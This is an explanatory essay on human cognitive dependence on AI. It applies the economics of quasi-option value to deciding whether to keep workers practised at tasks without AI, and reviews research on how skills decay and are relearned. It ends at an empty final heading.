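# Cognitive dependence on AI: which losses of human skill are irreversible, and what they cost in future options

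## What does it mean to depend on AI for thinking, and when is the loss irreversible?

A person or institution is cognitively dependent on AI when they can no longer do some piece of mental work acceptably without it, such as making a diagnosis, constructing a legal argument, or writing a computer program or a letter. According to *The AI Deskilling Paradox* in Communications of the ACM, the worry that machines erode people's skills goes back to the late nineteenth century, when factory machinery began to replace human labour on a large scale. Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, has extended this worry to reasoning and writing, which earlier machines mostly left to people. Researchers have mainly studied whether people lose abilities when they hand such work over. Fewer have studied whether people can regain those abilities, and how quickly, although that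 determines who can do without AI later.

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case from medical training. A second-year resident, a qualified doctor still training under supervision, used generative AI to write a patient note. The note was "flawless" in structure and detail, but the resident struggled to explain the reasoning behind it when asked directly.

### Three quantities

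The resident's performance with the tool was excellent. Unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task without the tool, looks poor, but a halting answer to one question is only weak evidence. Measuring it properly would require the resident to see a new patient and write the note without the tool. The anecdote gives no information about relearning cost, which is the time, money and teaching needed to restore a lost skill to a stated level.

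A hypothetical senior physician wrote such notes by hand for fifteen years and has let software write them for the last three. This physician and the resident both hand in a flawless note but struggle with the reasoning behind it. They would score about the same on a test that day. But the senior physician may need only a few weeks of practice to regain the skill, while the resident, who perhaps never learned to get from findings to a diagnosis, may need years of supervised cases.

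Most studies of AI and skill would miss the difference between these two doctors because they don't measure how hard it is to relearn a lost skill, which determines whether the loss is irreversible. A researcher can measure performance with and without the tool in an afternoon by setting a task and then switching the software off. To measure relearning, the researcher has to bring the same people back over weeks or months and record how much practice and teaching they need to reach their old standard. That is slow and expensive, and few teams do it. So a study can show that people do worse without AI but not whether they could regain the skill within a month.

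### Reliance, dependence and the ways to lose a skill

Reliance means using a tool for a task, whether or not one could still do the task without it. Dependence is reliance by a person or institution that can no longer do the task acceptably without the tool. The senior physician relied on the software from the first day and became dependent on it during those three years, probably without noticing when.

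A person can become dependent on AI without losing skill if the standard for doing a task "acceptably" rises. Suppose a programmer writes code by hand exactly as well as in 2022, but clients now set deadlines assuming that an AI agent does most of the typing. The programmer now depends on AI to meet those deadlines. Relearning would not help, but a client who allowed more time would.

Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task, such as writing a shopping list or asking a chatbot to put an argument in order. The term does not imply harm. Any harm comes when the offloaded work was also the practice that built or maintained a skill.

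Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had, through lack of practice. In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026) writes that software engineers have become managers of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and wonders how to manage "what I'm forgetting how to do myself". Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. The resident may be an example. A never-skilled person has nothing to relearn and has to learn the skill from the start.

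Tsim and colleagues list a further failure, mis-skilling, in which a learner picks up a flawed ability that passes for real learning. It could be the hardest failure to repair, because someone has to discover the flaw and the learner then has to drop a habit before building a better one. The researchers also give a reason not to treat all dependence as a defect. Their framework includes a path on which AI remains a permanent support and the learner's growing independence means using it deliberately. They think a complete medical training needs both this path and the older one, in which a human teacher's help gradually fades away. Whether a hospital can accept permanent support depends on how often the support fails and what its doctors can do when it does.

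### Irreversible by when?

The loss of a skill is irreversible for a given occasion when relearning it would take more time or money than the occasion allows. This definition is more useful than one that requires recovery to be impossible, because almost any skill can be recovered with unlimited time and money. Let *R* be the time a person needs to regain the skill to the required level with the teaching available, and *T* the time between the first warning and the moment the skill is needed. If *R* is greater than *T*, the loss is irreversible for that occasion.

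Suppose an engineer used to trace faults in her company's payment software by reading the code, but has left this to an AI agent for two years and would need a month of practice to regain the skill. If the company decides in January to stop using the agent in June, she has five months to relearn it, and the company loses little more than the time she spends practicing. But if the agent stops working tonight while payments are failing, she has only until morning, and the company is hardly better off than if she had never learned the skill.

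AI services do stop without warning. On 3 September 2026, users complained that they could not get Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok to work (Lyon, 2026, *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*). Four competing companies make these products, so a customer of one could not count on switching to another that day. Most work can wait until a short outage ends, but the engineer with failing payments is in trouble because her task can't wait.

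Irreversibility on this definition is a matter of degree. A skill that takes a day to recover is out of reach only in emergencies. One that takes a month is out of reach in any crisis that leaves less than a month to prepare, and one that takes ten years of training is out of reach for nearly everything that people plan for. Since nobody knows how much warning they will get, the practical question is how likely *T* is to fall short of *R*. (What it is worth paying to keep *R* small, for a need that may never arise, is a question of option value, the worth of keeping a choice open.)

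Whether a loss is reversible depends on the level of skill required as much as on the time available. The engineer might need a month to regain her old speed, but only three days to become able to find one fault slowly with a colleague's help. Anyone who calls a loss irreversible therefore needs to say what standard the person must reach, by when, and with whose help.

### A person, a generation, an institution, a society

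Of the factors that determine whether a loss of skill is reversible, the help available for recovering it changes most with scale. Janet Rafner, a management researcher at Aarhus University, told Communications of the ACM that unchecked deskilling can erode both individual expertise and the capacity of organisations. Besides these two separate losses, a generation of trainees can fail to learn a skill, and a whole society can lose the ability to perform it.

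A person who has let a skill lapse can usually find someone who has kept it and can coach them. They can also study textbooks and practise on old cases. A person near retirement may never regain the skill, but that may not matter much to anyone else.

In never-skilling, a generation of trainees never learns a skill. They are young and could still learn it, as long as older practitioners remain to teach them and somebody gives them beginners' work to learn on. In the same article, Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, made this point about programmers. He said that AI speeds up senior programmers, while younger ones lose the collaboration with experts that used to benefit them, so the field loses expertise it would have had later.

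Entry-level software jobs, where many developers learn the work, have become scarcer. Seldo (2026), in *A proposal*, cites Stanford research that found employment of developers aged 22 to 25 nearly 20 percent below its late-2022 peak, while hiring of senior engineers kept growing. Seldo also reports that juniors fell from 27 percent of newly hired engineers at Anthropic to 9 percent after 2025. These figures count jobs and don't measure skill, and some of these young people will learn elsewhere. Seldo infers AI's part in the decline largely from its timing.

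An institution's skill lies partly in its staff and partly in its arrangements, such as having enough people to do the work by hand, forms that still exist on paper, and a supervisor who knows who checks what. Ten clerks who can each do one step of a payroll cannot run it if nobody remembers how the steps fit together. But a hospital that has lost an ability may regain it within weeks by hiring staff from another hospital in town, which no individual doctor can do.

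A society has lost a skill when nobody within its reach can do the task or teach it. Recovery then has to start from written records, recordings, or foreigners willing to help.

At each level, recovering a lost skill depends on people outside that level who still have it. A doctor relearns from colleagues, and a hospital recruits from other hospitals. A loss can therefore be easy for each member of a group to reverse but very hard for the group as a whole. Suppose a hundred hospitals let the same skill lapse in the same five years, each counting on hiring a specialist if the need arose. Each was right at the start that it could hire one, but together they left no specialists to hire. A loss can also be permanent for an individual but easy for the group to reverse, as when a surgeon loses a skill for good and the hospital fills the post within a month.

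Teachers are needed to notice the loss as well as to repair it. The person who questioned the resident knew enough to tell a sound explanation from a poor one. Once the people with that knowledge have retired, a resident who writes a flawless note but explains it haltingly may not worry anyone. Jacob Sherson, who directs a centre at Aarhus University for combining human and machine intelligence, expects that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight".

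### How many people use AI, and how much

Reliance on AI is now common at work and grew quickly over the past year. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, an ongoing survey of US employees, has figures for August 2026, and Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives the same measures for August 2025.

| US employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 10% | 16% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 32% |
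| A few times a year or more | 45% | 53% |

Daily AI use varies widely by industry. In August 2026 it stood at 44 percent in technology, 29 percent in finance, 24 percent in professional services, and between 8 and 17 percent in the seven other industries that Gallup tracks. If dependence is forming, technology firms are the first place to look for it.

*Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2 percent of employed US adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for work in May 2026, but that this use took up only 6.3 percent of all working hours. The figures come from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, which draws on a national survey. If users work average hours, they spend about 14 percent of their working time using AI, or between five and six hours in a forty-hour week. They still work without AI for most of the week, which leaves room to practice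 their skills, unless the difficult thinking was concentrated in the hours they now spend using AI.

*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, November 2026) reports that frequent AI users say they spend less time searching and writing, yet most report no change in mental effort. This is mildly reassuring, but their effort may have shifted from composing text to checking it, and a person who checks all day gets little practice in composing.

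*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a poll of US adults taken in May for Elon University, found that 65 percent had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week, up from 52 percent in early 2025. Among users, 39 percent said they were growing overly dependent on these models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. This figure measures how dependent people feel, and people are poor judges of their own unaided ability. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which 95 to 98 percent overestimated how well they had done. If AI users misjudge themselves in the same direction, the 39 percent is more likely too low than too high, but only testing them without AI could settle it.

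The main risk for young people is never-skilling, because they are still learning the skills that older users might forget. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a survey by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the survey, 82 percent had used AI to look things up, 68 percent had asked it for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. Daily use was less common and varied by country. It was almost 40 percent in Brazil, around 35 percent in Japan and Italy, and 20 percent in the United States, Canada and Britain. Nearly half of respondents in those last three countries had used AI at most a few times in the past month.

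## What is the ability to manage without AI worth as an option?

Someone who can still do a job without AI holds an option. They may use the ability later or never, but keeping it takes hours of practice. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, first for wild land and then for factories, and their results help show when an option like this is worth keeping.

When a person who stops practising a skill can't easily start again, and will know more next year than they know now, the skill's value isn't simply the chance of needing it multiplied by what it would then be worth, minus the time and effort of staying in practice.

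### Decisions that nobody can take back

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how uncertainty about environmental damage should affect the decision to go ahead with a project. Henry reached a similar result that year in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*. In the basic problem, a landowner can preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods, but development is permanent. The owner doesn't know at first what the land will be worth in the second period, preserved or developed, but will find out before making the second decision.

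Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the mathematics. Let *B*₁(0) be the first-period benefit of preserved land, and let *B*₂(0) and *B*₂(1) be the uncertain second-period benefits of preserved and developed land. E stands for an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An owner who preserves the land now and decides again after the news can expect

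*B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0), *B*₂(1)}].

A careless analyst replaces each uncertain benefit with its average and chooses between the averages:

*B*₁(0) + max{E[*B*₂(0)], E[*B*₂(1)]}.

The first expression is never smaller than the second, because an owner who sees the outcome before choosing can pick the better use each time, while the careless analyst picks one use for every outcome. The difference between the two expressions is the quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open when information expected later could improve the decision. Only preserved land has this value, since an owner who has developed the land has no choice left to improve. The careless analyst undervalues preservation but values development correctly, so the mistake always favours development. Fisher writes that generations of cost-benefit analysts, "including the present author", have made this mistake.

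Quasi-option value is never negative, and it exists even for people who don't mind risk. The word "quasi" distinguishes it from an older concept in economics, called option value, which depends on how much people dislike risk and can be negative.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development, an imaginary charge that would lead a careless analyst to the right decision. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be the right one. Irreversibility lowers the action's benefits, which the owner then weighs against the costs "in the usual way".

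Economists who study business investment developed a related idea, in which the permanent act is a firm spending money it can't get back, rather than a landowner destroying something. Dixit and Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) made this approach widely known. Pindyck's earlier paper *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives a simple example. A firm can build a widget factory for $800, and the factory will make one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10 percent interest the expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so building now brings an expected profit of $300. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the plan is worth $386 today, so being able to wait adds $86.

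A firm that invests "kills" its option to wait, as Pindyck puts it, and should count the lost option as a cost of investing. Waiting also costs the firm the first year's revenue. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once.

Both kinds of irreversibility matter for skills. People may not be able to regain a skill they have let lapse, but keeping it up takes hours of practice that they cannot get back.

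### An engineer's practice, in numbers

Suppose the payment company whose engineer had lost the ability to trace faults by hand also employs an engineer who still can, because she spends a few hours each week finding faults without the AI agent. Those hours cost the company $8,000 a year. There is a 10 percent chance that next year an important client, which is reviewing its suppliers, will insist on having people rather than agents repair its software. Her skill would then be worth $100,000 to the company. The yearly upkeep is *m* = 8 and the value is *V* = 100, both in thousands of dollars, and the probability is *p* = 0.1. Assume for now that if she stops practising she can't recover the skill in time.

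If the company commits now to paying for her practice in both years, it spends 16 and expects to gain 0.1 × 100 = 10, an expected net loss of 6. If it lets the skill lapse, it spends nothing and gains nothing. A company that compared only these two plans would let the skill lapse.

But the client will announce its decision before the second year begins. The company can pay for one year of practice, wait for the announcement, and pay for the second year only if the client insists. That plan is worth

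−8 + 0.1 × (100 − 8) = +1.2.

The quasi-option value is 7.2, the difference between +1.2 and −6. It comes from the nine cases out of ten in which the client doesn't insist and the company saves the second year's upkeep of 8.

The two traditions give different values for this example. Fisher argued that Arrow and Fisher's option value was equivalent to Dixit and Pindyck's, but later work found that they differ. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines both exactly. Quasi-option value is what the news is worth to someone who has kept the option open, which here is 7.2. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is how much better off the decision maker is than under the best plan that ignores the chance to wait. Here that plan is to let the skill lapse, which is worth 0, so their option value is 1.2. Traeger's decision rule connects the two figures. Letting the skill lapse looks better than committing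 to two years by 6, but the news is worth 7.2 to a company that keeps its engineer in practice, so practice is better by 1.2. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the term for Dixit and Pindyck's quantity.

Whichever name the company uses, it should count the benefit only once. Fisher and Hanemann agree with a critic, Freeman, that quasi-option value is a result of a proper analysis, not an input to it. A company that has calculated the 1.2 has already included the value of the news, so adding 7.2 would count it twice.

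A gain of 1.2 is also small. If the client took two years to decide, the company would pay for two years of practice before it knew the answer, and the plan would be worth −16 + 9.2 = −6.8. If the probability fell below about 8.7 percent (8 ÷ 92), even one year of practice would cost more than it was worth. With higher stakes, though, practice can be worthwhile at a much lower probability. If the chance that the company will need the skill is only 1 in 100, but $1 million is at risk if it does, a year of practice is worth −8 + 0.01 × 992 = +1.92.

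### What if she can relearn it?

So far a lapsed skill has been gone for good. Now suppose the engineer can relearn it at a cost *k*, which the company pays on top of the second year's upkeep. A company that let the skill lapse would retrain her only if the client insisted, and only if the skill was worth the expense. Compared with letting the skill lapse, keeping it in practice then gains

−*m* + *p* × min(*k*, *V* − *m*).

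The company pays to maintain the skill whatever happens. In return, with probability *p*, it avoids the cost of relearning or, if relearning is too expensive to be worthwhile, the loss of everything the skill would have earned.

| Relearning cost *k* | Value of letting the skill lapse | Value of practising | Gain from practising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.2 | 1.2 | −5 |
| 80 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.2 | 1.2 | +1 |
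| 92 or more | 0 | 1.2 | +1.2 |

The break-even cost of retraining is the upkeep divided by the probability, 8 / 0.1 = 80. If retraining costs less than that, the company does better to let the skill lapse and retrain her if the need arises. A lapsed skill that is cheap to restore is itself an option, and it costs nothing to hold. At *k* = 30 it is worth 6.2, about five times as much as the skill she keeps in practice.

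AI may well make relearning cheaper. An AI tutor could plant faults in a copy of the software, let the engineer search for them, and then explain what she missed. Suppose, using invented figures, that relearning costs 30 with such a tutor and 90 without one. Only studies that retrain people can supply real figures. If the client insists on human repairs, the company can still use the tutor, so relearning costs 30 and the company was right to let the skill lapse.

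But the company might instead need her skill because the AI service has failed, as in the September outage, or because it has found that it can't trust the agent's work. The AI tutor is then unavailable or suspect too, so relearning costs 90.

The company should average the relearning cost over the days when it needs the skill, not over ordinary days. If the tutor works on 99 ordinary days out of 100, the average over those days is 30.6, far below the break-even point. If AI is unavailable or untrusted on a share *s* of the days when the skill is needed, the expected relearning cost is 30 + 60*s*, and the gain from practising is −5 + 6*s*, which is positive only if *s* is greater than five sixths. So the company should pay for the practice if it wants the skill almost entirely as a backup for AI, and let the skill lapse if it mainly worries about its client's preferences.

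The company could also try to reduce the cost of relearning in a crisis. An AI tutor running on the company's own computers would still work during an outage at the supplier, but it wouldn't help much if the company had stopped trusting AI altogether. In that case, the company would need written exercises or a human teacher.

Spending more on training speeds up recovery only to a point. If the recovery time *R* is longer than the time available, *T*, no training budget will help, and the company is in the bottom row of the table. A company is worst off when the need is sudden, failing to meet it would cause a large loss, and relearning the skill depends on the same AI that has just failed.

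### When the argument for waiting fails

Waiting has value only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime. Fisher says this directly, and the OECD chapter makes the same point about uncertainty that nobody can resolve. If the client announced nothing, the engineer's company would have to decide about the second year without new information, and a first year of practice would lead to an expected loss of 6.

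A skill can still be worth keeping as insurance, even when no new information is expected. If there were a 10 percent chance each year after the first that the client would call on the company, the company would spend 8 a year and expect to gain 10 a year from the second year on, breaking even in the fifth. But this is an argument for permanent upkeep, and it has to be justified by the ordinary figures for cost, probability and value.

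The argument is also weaker when reversal is easy, as the top row of the table shows. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, notes that some things prove more reversible than people expected. It also warns that delay can reduce the benefits of acting or miss the chance to act. Pindyck makes the same point about firms that face a competitor's arrival or an expiring patent. An engineering team that postpones AI for a year to protect its skills may lose customers it can't win back.

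A decision to preserve the option can also be hard to undo. Suppose the only way to keep the engineer in practice were a two-year training contract, payable in full. The company couldn't stop after the announcement, and its flexible plan worth +1.2 would turn back into the commitment worth −6. The OECD chapter describes a larger version of this problem in climate policy, where governments can't recover what they spend on cutting emissions and can't reverse the warming if they wait. When both choices carry irreversible losses, decision-makers have to compare those losses, because irreversibility alone doesn't favor either choice.

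Sometimes people can learn only by taking the step they are unsure about. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and give the example of oil off the Californian coast, where a company may have to drill to find out whether a field is worth developing. They accept that this strengthens the case for some development, but think dependent learning is rarer than learning from separate research, such as biologists studying the medicinal properties of plants in a threatened forest.

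Learning about AI probably takes both observation and use. A company can read about other firms' failures without using an agent, but it has to try one to find out how well it handles the company's own software. How much it has to try matters a great deal. In the model that Fisher and Hanemann criticise, even the smallest amount of development yields all the information. If AI works like that, the company could learn what it needs from a trial on one product while its engineers kept tracing faults by hand in the others.

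### Does the prospect of news always favour more practice?

The engineer's company either pays for her practice or doesn't. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, regard it as settled that for all-or-nothing choices like this one, the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for keeping the option open. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. But an employer can usually choose how much practice to pay for, such as two hours a week or ten. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, noted that some of the theory's original conclusions need modifying for such choices of degree.

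Epstein showed in 1980 that the results of the 1974 papers came from special cases. He derived one condition under which the prospect of better information leads people to keep more flexibility, and another under which it leads them to keep less. He argued that the effect fails when second-period benefits depend directly on what one did in the first period. Skills are often like this, since what an hour of practice achieves next year depends on how much one practised this year.

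In one of Epstein's models, a firm must buy machinery before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price leads the firm to buy fewer machines now if workers can easily replace them, and more if they can't. By analogy, an employer that could quickly bring in contractors next year has less reason to keep its own staff in practice while it waits for more information.

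In climate policy, many economists had argued that governments should cut emissions more today than they would if no new knowledge were coming, because warming is hard to reverse and scientists will know more later. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his analysis can't determine whether the prospect of learning calls for larger or smaller cuts now. They then added learning to an empirical climate model and found that, for most parameter values, it called for smaller cuts now. This can happen because money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, and a government that later gets bad news may be able to cut harder then. Practising a skill is a similar precaution, since what is spent on it can't be recovered either. If an employer could quickly make up for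 lost practice after bad news, the expectation of news would be a reason to practise less in the meantime.

Narain and colleagues think the exceptions are few. They show that some conditions other economists thought necessary for the effect are only sufficient, so the effect can occur in models that violate them. They found two real exceptions but consider them special and probably of little practical importance. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* offers a test that is easier to apply. The effect holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. According to the same paper, the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

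The engineer's case passes that test, but the margin depends on whether a lapsed skill can be relearned, and at what cost. If it can't be relearned, the client's announcement is worth 7.2 to a company that has kept its engineer in practice and nothing to one that hasn't. If relearning costs 30, the announcement is still worth 7.2 to the first company, but it is worth 6.2 to the second, which can wait for it before deciding whether to retrain. The announcement then adds only 1 to the advantage of keeping the engineer in practice.

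Few studies have measured quasi-option value in the real world, and their results disagree. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest was worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of committing now instead of learning for another year was more than 75 percent of what people would pay. Figures for forests and lakes can't be applied directly to fault-tracing or diagnosis. But the Costa Rican result suggests that an employer should estimate the cost of maintaining a skill, the chance of needing it and the cost of relearning it before trying to refine the value of waiting.

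### Who pays for the fallback?

The company in the example paid for the engineer's practice and would have received the whole benefit. Often, whoever pays would receive only part of it. Suppose ten companies in a city use the same payment software, and one engineer who can work without AI could rescue all of them. Her skill is worth 100 in total, or 10 to each company. A company that paid for her practice alone would expect −8 + 0.1 × (10 − 8) = −7.8, so none of them pays. If they shared the cost equally, each would come out ahead by 0.12.

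Sharing is fragile too, because a company that lets the other nine pay, and still gets help in the crisis, expects a gain of 1 instead of 0.12. All ten companies have this incentive, and if they all act on it, the city has no engineer.

People can benefit from having a service available even if they never use it. Reiling and Anderson, in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, trace the debate over this benefit, called option value, to Weisbrod, who introduced the concept in 1964. A railway has some value to people who drive every day, because their cars might break down, but a railway funded by ticket sales earns nothing from them until that happens. Similarly, a worker's ability to manage without AI has value as a backup but earns her nothing extra while AI works. She might pay for the practice herself if she could charge the full value of her skill in a crisis, but an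 employee on a fixed salary usually can't do that.

If one engineer in the city stays in practice, she can also teach the others, which might cut their relearning cost from 90 to 30. Each of them can then sensibly let the skill lapse as long as someone else keeps it up, which is the same trap that caught the hundred hospitals.

The companies need a trained reserve, a group of people kept in practice so that others can call on them or learn from them, but not everyone has to keep practising. Keeping ten engineers in practice would cost the city 80 a year, and if one is enough to rescue all ten companies, most of that money is wasted. The size of the reserve should depend on how many companies are likely to need help at once. A reserve that is large enough for scattered failures is too small if AI services fail for everyone on the same night, because one engineer can't be in ten places.

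### Using AI opens options too

The calculations so far have counted saved upkeep as the only benefit of letting a skill lapse, which understates the benefits of relying on AI. Pindyck notes that many of a firm's investment opportunities come from technological knowledge, managerial resources and reputation built up over time, and that these opportunities make up a substantial part of most firms' market value. People who work with AI every day build up similar knowledge. They learn which tasks an agent handles well and how to check its work, and they may attempt projects they would never have started by hand.

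Suppose the engineer could spend the same hours learning to direct a team of agents. This also costs 8 a year, and there is a 30 percent chance that next year the company will find a use for it worth 50. The option is worth −8 + 0.3 × (50 − 8) = 4.6, more than the 1.2 that her manual practice was worth when she had no way to relearn the skill. If she has time for only one of the two, she should learn to direct agents.

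A different guess about the probabilities would reverse the ranking, and they are hard to guess because nobody knows what people will want to do with or without AI in ten years. Employers also tend to notice the benefits of using AI before the harm of losing a skill, because the benefits appear in this quarter's output and the harm appears only when someone needs the skill.

Skill in directing agents loses its value when AI fails, which is when the ability to work without them becomes valuable. A comparison of expected values leaves this out, but a company that a single bad week could ruin should consider it, and may reasonably accept a lower average return in exchange for a fallback. Unlike a single engineer, a company with twenty engineers can keep two in practice at working without agents and let the other eighteen get as good with agents as they can.

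## How fast do unused skills fade, and how fast do they come back?

The engineer's company needs to know how much of her skill would fade in a year without practice, and how much practice would bring it back. Both amounts were assumed in the example. Psychologists have measured how skills fade hundreds of times since the early twentieth century, but have measured recovery much less often.

### How much people lose

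The main estimates come from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. Arthur and colleagues published the older one in 1998. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reviews their results and adds a larger analysis.

Some experiments count errors and others count seconds or points, so a meta-analyst has to convert the results to a common scale. The usual scale is the effect size *d*:

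*d* = (average score after the break − average score at the end of training) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If trainees average 80 points at the end of a course, with a standard deviation of 10, and 70 points six months later, then *d* is −1. After that drop, a trainee who was average at the end of the course would score higher than only 16 percent of the class did then, and one who had outscored 90 percent would score higher than about 61 percent.

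Across 189 data points from 53 articles, Arthur and colleagues found that people tested within a day of training had lost almost nothing (*d* = −0.01), while those tested after more than a year had lost a great deal (*d* = −1.4). Losses were larger on mental tasks (−1.15) than on physical ones (−0.75), and larger for accuracy (−1.02) than for speed (−0.33). People who hand work to AI are exposed to the larger losses, because they mostly hand over mental work in which accuracy matters.

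But the loss did not grow steadily between those two end points. In the results that Tatel reprints, the average loss was −1.01 after one to seven days but only −0.65 after one to three months. People don't regain a skill by waiting, so the difference probably arose because the short and long experiments used different tasks. Tatel suspects that artificial tasks, such as memorising nonsense syllables, increased the early losses. The estimate for more than a year comes from just three data points, and the reprinted table puts it at −1.27, not −1.4.

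Tatel's own analysis, published with Phillip Ackerman as *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers only skills that involve movement, such as putting a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe. It uses 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. After a small drop soon after training, people lost 0.08 standard deviations a month on measures of accuracy, and 0.06 on measures of speed and on those that mixed speed and accuracy.

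How serious such a loss is depends on how much people had gained from training. Tatel also estimated those gains and calculated how much would remain after a period with little or no practice.

| Time without regular practice | Accuracy gain left | Speed gain left | Mixed gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 68% | 83% | 69% |
| 6 months | 52% | 72% | 61% |
| 12 months | 20% | 52% | 46% |
| 24 months | 0% | 12% | 16% |

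The bottom row is mostly extrapolation. Of the 493 breaks in Tatel's main analysis, 44 percent were shorter than a week and only 14 lasted more than a year. Tatel fitted a straight line, which, if extended far enough, would put people's accuracy below its level before training. That is hard to believe.

The averages are also a poor guide to any particular skill. The length of the break explained only about 14 percent of the variation in accuracy results and 5 percent in speed results. Tatel found that people kept real-world skills better than laboratory ones, and complex skills better than simple ones, perhaps because they had put more effort into learning them. The instructions people received also mattered, but Tatel thinks this may only show that they traded speed against accuracy differently after the break. Most of these patterns were clear for only some measures.

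For an employer, the most useful finding is that people kept their accuracy better if they occasionally performed the task, even if only in an earlier test. *Surgery and technical skill decay* (De Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 41 studies, includes a study of 46 US Navy medics that suggests how little practice might be enough. The medics learned to cut an emergency airway through the front of the neck, and each returned for one test. Of those tested after six months, 32 percent still met the standard, and of those tested after a year, 14 percent did. Of those tested after two years, who had had one refresher session, 60 percent did. The groups were small, but if the effect is real, one refresher more than made up for being tested eighteen months later.

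Experienced doctors may also need little practice to maintain their skills. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* (Oskar, Prehoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 44 senior emergency physicians. Those who inserted at least three breathing tubes a year, or supervised at least five insertions, tended to be proficient. This is only a correlation, and hospitals may give such cases to doctors who are already good at them.

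Tatel left out tasks without a substantial physical component, so none of this directly measures how fast someone forgets how to trace a software fault or build a legal argument. The evidence on mental skills is the older, rougher figure of −1.15. Most people in these experiments also stopped doing the task almost completely, unlike pilots or endoscopists, who keep working with a machine's help.

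### Savings in relearning

In 378 of the 1,352 effect sizes that Tatel recorded, people did better after the break than before it. Many of those breaks were very short, so the test was effectively more training. Tatel also suspects that people were relearning the skill during the test. A golfer who misses the first putt by two feet and then lands the next nine within six inches of the hole will have a good average, which hides the initial loss.

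A researcher who wants to measure forgetting has to remove this effect. An employer who is deciding whether to let a skill lapse wants to know how large it is, and psychology has had a way to measure it since 1885. In that year Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then timed how long he took to learn them again. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, define his measure, called savings, as

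*Q* = (*L* − *L*ₜ) / *L*,

where *L* is the time he first needed to learn the material and *L*ₜ is the time he needed to relearn it after a delay *t*. If relearning takes as long as learning did, savings are 0. If he has forgotten nothing, they are 1.

In one of his experiments, Ebbinghaus needed 1,270 seconds to learn a set of lists he had never studied. When he had spent about that long the day before reading the lists 32 times, he needed 863 seconds, about a third less, even though he could no longer recite them. After 64 readings he needed 454 seconds. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) reports similar results from a repeat of his main experiment, in which one volunteer spent 70 hours learning lists and relearning them after delays of up to 31 days.

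Murre and Chessa prove that if memory strength grows in proportion to study time, savings equal the fraction of the memory that remains. If a fraction *f* remains after a delay, the learner has to rebuild the missing 1 − *f*, which takes (1 − *f*) × *L*, where *L* is the original learning time. The savings *Q*, the share of the original learning time that the learner no longer needs, therefore equal *f*, however well the person learned the material at first.

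The proof assumes that people learn at a steady rate, which fits Ebbinghaus's syllables very well but probably doesn't fit professional skills. People who practise a task usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly, so an hour of relearning may restore much more skill than the last hour of the original training added. An employer can still use the savings figure without knowing what fraction of a memory survives. If the engineer took 500 hours to learn fault-tracing and her savings after two years are 0.8, she needs 100 hours to relearn it, and the company can compare that with the time it has.

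Researchers rarely use the method now. Murre and Chessa give several technical reasons, including that people get better at the procedure itself with practice.

The longest delays on record come from psychologists who experimented on themselves. Tatel describes one who learned to type over five months of daily practice in the early twentieth century, then tested how fast he could regain the skill after 25 years without practice and again after 50 years, when he was over 80. Others tried typing after two years and juggling after six. They usually couldn't match their old standard at first, but they regained it faster than they had first reached it. Each experiment tested only one or two people on a simple skill, and most of these people were probably very motivated.

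De Andres Crespo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small modern experiment. Ten first-year residents practised moving virtual rings in a simulator, in versions of the task that were also mentally demanding. Their scores fell significantly from the fourth month on, but they needed fewer sessions to regain their standard than to reach it the first time.

### A year without microsurgery

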